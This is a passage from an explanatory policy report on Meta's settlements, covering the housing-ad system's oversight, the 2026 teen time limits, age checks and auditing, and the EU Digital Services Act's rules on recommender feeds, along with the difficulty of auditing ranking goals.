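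Budget splitting may also face a legal obstacle, because separate campaigns for Black and white users would use race openly, and Meta has noted that it may not always be allowed to use demographic traits directly in such decisions. Imana and colleagues use budget splitting to show that a fairer audience doesn't have to cost advertisers as much as it does under Meta's system, and the results on reach and cost support that. They don't propose it as a finished replacement.

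### After June 2026

Court oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have said publicly whether the system has kept running since then, or whether anyone still checks its results.

The published results stop almost two years before oversight was due to end. The Justice Department's case page, last updated on January 21, 2025, lists only five reports, the latest covering May to August 2024. The reviewer may have checked the five full reporting periods that remained, but the page shows no results for them.

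ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, recorded on July 9, 2026 that Meta still required US advertisers to label ads for housing, employment and financial services. But the label also triggers targeting restrictions, so Meta could still require it even if it had switched off the bid adjustments.

If the settlement ended on schedule, its coverage targets no longer bind Meta. The hair ad's results under the employment and credit labels give some reason for concern, because they show how much weaker the system could be where Meta had no such targets.

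Outside researchers could repeat the paired test to find out whether the system still works. Running the hair ad with and without the housing label on three audiences would take six ads and cost $120 at the original budgets. If the labelled ads were now nearly as skewed as the unlabelled ones, that would probably mean Meta had weakened the system or switched it off.

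## What limits have courts and regulators placed on recommendation feeds?

On August 26, 2026, a federal judge in Oakland, California, ordered Meta to limit how long and at what hours teenagers can use Instagram and Facebook. The order is a consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce. It leaves Meta largely free to choose how it ranks posts and videos within those limits. The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates ranking more directly, mainly by requiring platforms to explain it, offer an alternative and assess its risks.

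A regulator can change what a feed optimizes, for example by requiring users' later ratings to count alongside watch time. It can also leave that goal unchanged and impose a hard limit, such as a maximum number of notifications per day.

A limit imposed from outside the system can still change which rankings its training rewards. Suppose one video ranking would keep a teenager watching for three hours a day and another for two and a half. Under a two-hour cap, both produce two hours, so training on total daily watch time would no longer favor the first. But a system trained on watch time per video would rank videos as before.

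Little is public about how Meta trains the feeds in question. Facebook has used reinforcement learning to time notifications, and Meta has used it to decide how many ads to show in a session. Neither example shows whether, or how much, Meta uses it to rank the videos that teenagers see, but the limits apply regardless of the training method.

### Two hours a day and no use overnight

The states alleged that Meta had designed its apps to ensnare young people, misled the public about the risks and illegally collected data on children under 13. Meta denied the allegations and settled about a week into the trial. The agreement covers 51 state and territorial attorneys general and took effect on August 27, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), which goes through the terms in detail. The main ones for users under 18 are:

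| Feature | Default | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | two hours, added up across both apps | only a parent can loosen it |
| Night block | midnight to 6 a.m. | only a parent can lift it |
| Notifications in school hours | muted 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays, August 15 to June 15 | a parent can adjust it |
| Like and reaction counts | hidden | only a parent can show them |
| Feed without personalization | off | the teenager can choose it, and a parent can require it |
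| Autoplay | on | the teenager can turn it off, and a parent can require that |

Meta must also mute push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, and show a notice after any 15 minutes of continuous use. These interruptions and the new feed option are due in late December 2026. The time limit and most other product changes are due by late February 2027, so there are no results yet.

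Messaging, time spent in settings and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count toward the two hours, unless the videos have been padded or stitched together from shorter clips. A teenager could watch two hours of short videos and then two 25-minute ones. When a teenager reaches the limit, Meta is not allowed to suggest switching to long videos, messaging or another of its apps. PPC Land argues that the exemption for long videos still gives the company a reason to move teenagers toward them. A feed trained to maximize total time could learn to do this by itself, since long videos would keep adding minutes after the limit had stopped short ones.

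The daily limit and night block last five years unless Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent limits. If they do, both restrictions become stricter and last for the rest of the ten-year agreement. The night block would then run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and the daily limit would be 60 minutes per app and 120 minutes in total. The new daily limit would take an hour a day from someone who uses only Instagram but would not affect someone who splits two hours evenly between Instagram and Facebook.

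If Meta accepts a stricter daily limit in another state within two years, the same limit will apply in the 51 jurisdictions. If one of those jurisdictions gives a rival a more lenient deal, that jurisdiction must loosen Meta's terms to match.

Earlier that month, a New Mexico court set a monthly cap instead of a daily one, at 90 hours for each under-18 account. That is 50% more than the 60 hours allowed over 30 days by a two-hour daily limit. A monthly cap also allows very heavy use on some days, since a teenager could spend ten hours a day on the app for nine days before reaching it.

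### Who counts as a teenager

All these limits depend on Meta knowing who is under 18. By August 2027, it must check the age of every user in the states covered and limit the share of teenagers it mistakes for adults. If it uses a commercial age check, it may misclassify up to 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds and 3% of those aged 13 to 15. If it builds its own, the ceilings for the same groups are 14% and 7% in the first year, falling to 10% and 5% a year later.

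With 1,000 users in each age group, a commercial age check could meet its targets while treating 130 of the 2,000 teenagers as adults. Those 130 would not get the time limit or the night block by default. The daily limit could therefore work on every account labelled as a teenager's and still miss 6.5% of teenagers.

The Center for Digital Democracy objects in *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) that Meta has a commercial interest in how its systems classify users. The agreement partly addresses this by requiring an accredited outside body to test each method every year, including across race, gender and disability. Ortutay's *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids* (2026) reports that Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified for the states, considers the age section "reasonably good" because it has goals and independent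 testing.

Teenagers can also open second accounts. Meta must apply one daily allowance across the accounts a teenager has linked, and must use device identifiers, phone numbers and email addresses to find unlinked ones. Each year it must show the independent auditor how well this matching works.

### Does any term change the ranking?

Under the published terms, users who choose the feed option get posts from friends and followed accounts in chronological order. This option comes closest to giving the feed a new goal, but none of the terms sets one. Meta must offer the choice within 10 days of identifying a new teenage account and then every 90 days, unless the teenager turns the reminders off. Meta can't preselect an answer.

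Perhaps few teenagers will accept a chronological feed. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design*, which concludes that the settlement leaves the algorithmic feed "largely untouched", reports that internal Meta data showed some optional safety tools reached less than 2% of users. A direct question every three months will probably do better than a setting that users have to find. But a chronological feed can be dull or full of spam, and many teenagers may try it and switch back.

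The institute adds that the EU has had a similar option for years without measurable evidence that young people are happier or better off. This lack of evidence says little about the feed itself, because if 2% of users switched and their satisfaction rose by a tenth, average satisfaction would rise by only 0.2%, which would be hard to detect.

Another term requires Meta to keep interrupting repeated exposure to posts that are acceptable individually but may do harm in large numbers, such as those about dieting, muscular bodies or emotional distress. This limits a running total, much like the constraints in a constrained Markov decision process, and it affects what the feed can show next. But PPC Land's account gives no threshold, and Meta says it already does this on Instagram, so the term mostly stops the company from abandoning an existing practice.

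The agreement also bars Meta from using data from children under 13 to target ads or optimize its algorithms, though Meta may keep the data to improve its age detection.

California has tried to restrict personalized feeds directly with S.B. 976. In its challenge, Meta (2025) argued that selecting and arranging posts for teenagers is speech protected by the First Amendment. Limits on hours and notifications are probably less open to this objection, because they don't control what a company recommends. PPC Land reports that on August 5, 2026, three weeks before the consent judgment, a federal judge ruled that minors' algorithmic feeds are not protected speech. If higher courts agree, states will have more room to regulate the ranking itself.

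### What the auditor can see

Meta and a committee of up to six attorney general offices must jointly choose an independent auditor, and Meta pays the auditor's reasonable costs. The auditor can interview staff and examine systems, internal documents and raw data, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Guidehouse, the housing-ad reviewer, had much less access and worked mostly from counts that Meta supplied. Meta can withhold legally privileged material but must describe what it removed and why.

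This access covers whatever is reasonably relevant to carrying out the agreement, so an auditor could ask for the logs behind the two-hour limit. Asking for the weights in the ranking formula would be harder to justify, because no term sets a standard for them. The term on repeated exposure may support such a request, since checking compliance with it requires some knowledge of how the feed responds to what a teenager has already seen.

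The auditor's recommendations are generally not binding, but if the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must write a corrective plan, get the auditor's approval and begin the work within 90 days. The legal news service MLex describes the auditor as the agreement's key enforcement mechanism, which New Mexico did not get in its court order.

Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the full reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see the data. The auditor must publish a summary of each report that omits confidential material and lists any recommendations and whether Meta adopted them.

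The agreement runs for ten years, but the auditing lasts only five, according to EPIC, a US privacy group. PPC Land reports that the auditor's term ends 120 days after the fifth final report. Some obligations, such as the age checks, will therefore continue for years without this auditor. The stricter time limits could also fall outside the audited period if they take effect late in the decade.

The two sides had until October 26, 2026, to choose an auditor, but neither appears to have announced one. Each report covers four quarters, and the draft, Meta's comments and the final version can take up to 90 more days. If the first period begins with the auditor's term in late October 2026, the first final report would arrive around the end of January 2028. By then the two-hour limit should have been in effect for about 11 months.

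### Parents, content and other apps

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers worried about "backdoors" around the parental controls and about teenagers whose parents can't or won't supervise their accounts, according to the Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026). She still entered the judgment that day, saying she would not prolong the litigation "for a tweak".

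The second worry applies to some terms much more than others. A teenager with no supervising parent keeps the two-hour limit and the night block, because nobody can lift them, but has no parent to require the chronological feed or turn off autoplay. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that fewer than 1% of young US users were enrolled in parental supervision. If that stays true, the default limits will apply to nearly every teenager Meta identifies, while the protections parents must switch on will reach very few. Enrolment will probably rise once teenagers start asking their parents for more time. Some may pose as their own parents, so Meta must keep improving its checks that a supervisor is an adult.

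Other critics object to what teenagers see during the two hours the cap allows. Béjar told Ortutay that two hours of cigarettes a day would still be harmful. Josh Golin of the child-safety group Fairplay wanted recommendation algorithms off by default, and Jennifer King of Stanford University pointed out to Bansal and Hendrix that infinite scroll remains. These objections are fair, but the cap still directly addresses the harm if it comes mainly from lost sleep or hours spent scrolling, though if the harm comes from the content, the cap helps only by reducing how much teenagers see.

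In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta warns that teenagers who face limits on one app "simply move to another" and urges TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. Some switching seems very likely, since the apps offer similar videos. But Meta cites no figures for how much switching occurs, and it would benefit commercially if its rivals faced the same limits. The states also have money at stake, because about $5 billion of the roughly $17 billion settlement depends on rivals accepting comparable terms.

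Because the agreement did not cover every state when it took effect, researchers could measure how much teenagers switch from Meta's apps to others. Florida was not part of it, so they could compare how teenagers' time on TikTok and YouTube changes there and in the covered states. If that time rises by 30 minutes a day more in the covered states than in Florida, while time on Meta's apps falls by an hour more, about half of the reduction has moved to TikTok and YouTube. Florida has its own rules and trends, so a comparison over several years with more than one outside state would be more convincing.

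### What Europe requires of the ranking

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, all but the smallest online platforms must state in their terms which main factors determine their recommendations and why some matter more than others. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Every year, they must assess the risks their services create, including risks to minors and to people's mental well-being, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Those steps can include changing recommender systems, including their ranking objectives, but the law sets no numerical limits for feeds to meet.

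These large platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it is negative or positive with comments, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to adopt them or explain what it will do instead. The platform must then publish the audit report, but can remove confidential information.

An audit of the disclosure duty tests whether the platform's description is accurate, which is a fairly low standard. A company could truthfully write that it ranks videos by predicted watch time and likes, and that watch time matters more because it better reflects interest. That description would be accurate whether a like counted as much as one second of watch time or as much as 30 seconds. The duty to reduce risks is more demanding, but an auditor has to judge which steps are reasonable.

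The duty to offer an unprofiled feed is easier to enforce. In October 2025, after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make this feed easier for Dutch users to reach and to remember their choice when they reopened the app. The US agreement similarly lets teenagers make the chronological feed their default.

The European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, has since turned to addictive design. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the law through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalized recommender. TikTok rejected the findings. According to PPC Land, the Commission issued preliminary findings against Instagram and Facebook on July 10 over the same four features. In April, it had also preliminarily found that Meta was failing to keep children under 13 off both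 apps. Companies can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission makes a final decision, which can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

PPC Land is generous in counting three of the four features as addressed by the US judgment, because only the notification rule applies by default. Teenagers in the United States get autoplay and the personalized feed unless they or their parents choose otherwise.

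### Checking a time cap and checking a goal

An outside researcher can test the two-hour limit on a phone by opening an account for a 15-year-old, scrolling for two hours and checking whether the app locks. She could repeat the test with two linked accounts, at midnight, and with long videos. Each test has a clear pass or fail result that doesn't depend on Meta's ranking code. She can't tell from these tests how many teenagers Meta has mistaken for adults, which is why the audited error rates matter.

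A ranking goal is much harder to infer from outside. In the two-video example from the first section, people watch video A for longer but like it less often. A feed that maximizes a weighted score shows only A at any weight from zero to just under 500 seconds per like, so someone who sees only A can't tell whether the company ignores likes or values each one at eight minutes of watch time. With thousands of videos, a researcher could narrow the range, but she would also need to know the company's predictions for each viewer.

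An auditor with full access could read the weights but would still have to work out how they affect the feed. The same weights can produce a different feed after users' tastes change, and a learned score such as Kuaishou's can combine predictions differently for each user. The auditor would need live experiments to see how a change in the goal affected teenagers, and a standard for deciding which result was acceptable.

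Regulators could avoid part of this difficulty by limiting what the feed shows. For example, they could require that no more than 5 of any 100 videos recommended to a teenager promote dieting. An auditor could count these from the logs without knowing the goal, much as the housing-ad reviewer counts impressions. People would still disagree over which videos promote dieting, and a company could meet the limit by labeling fewer videos as dieting promotion, so an auditor would also have to check a sample of the labels.
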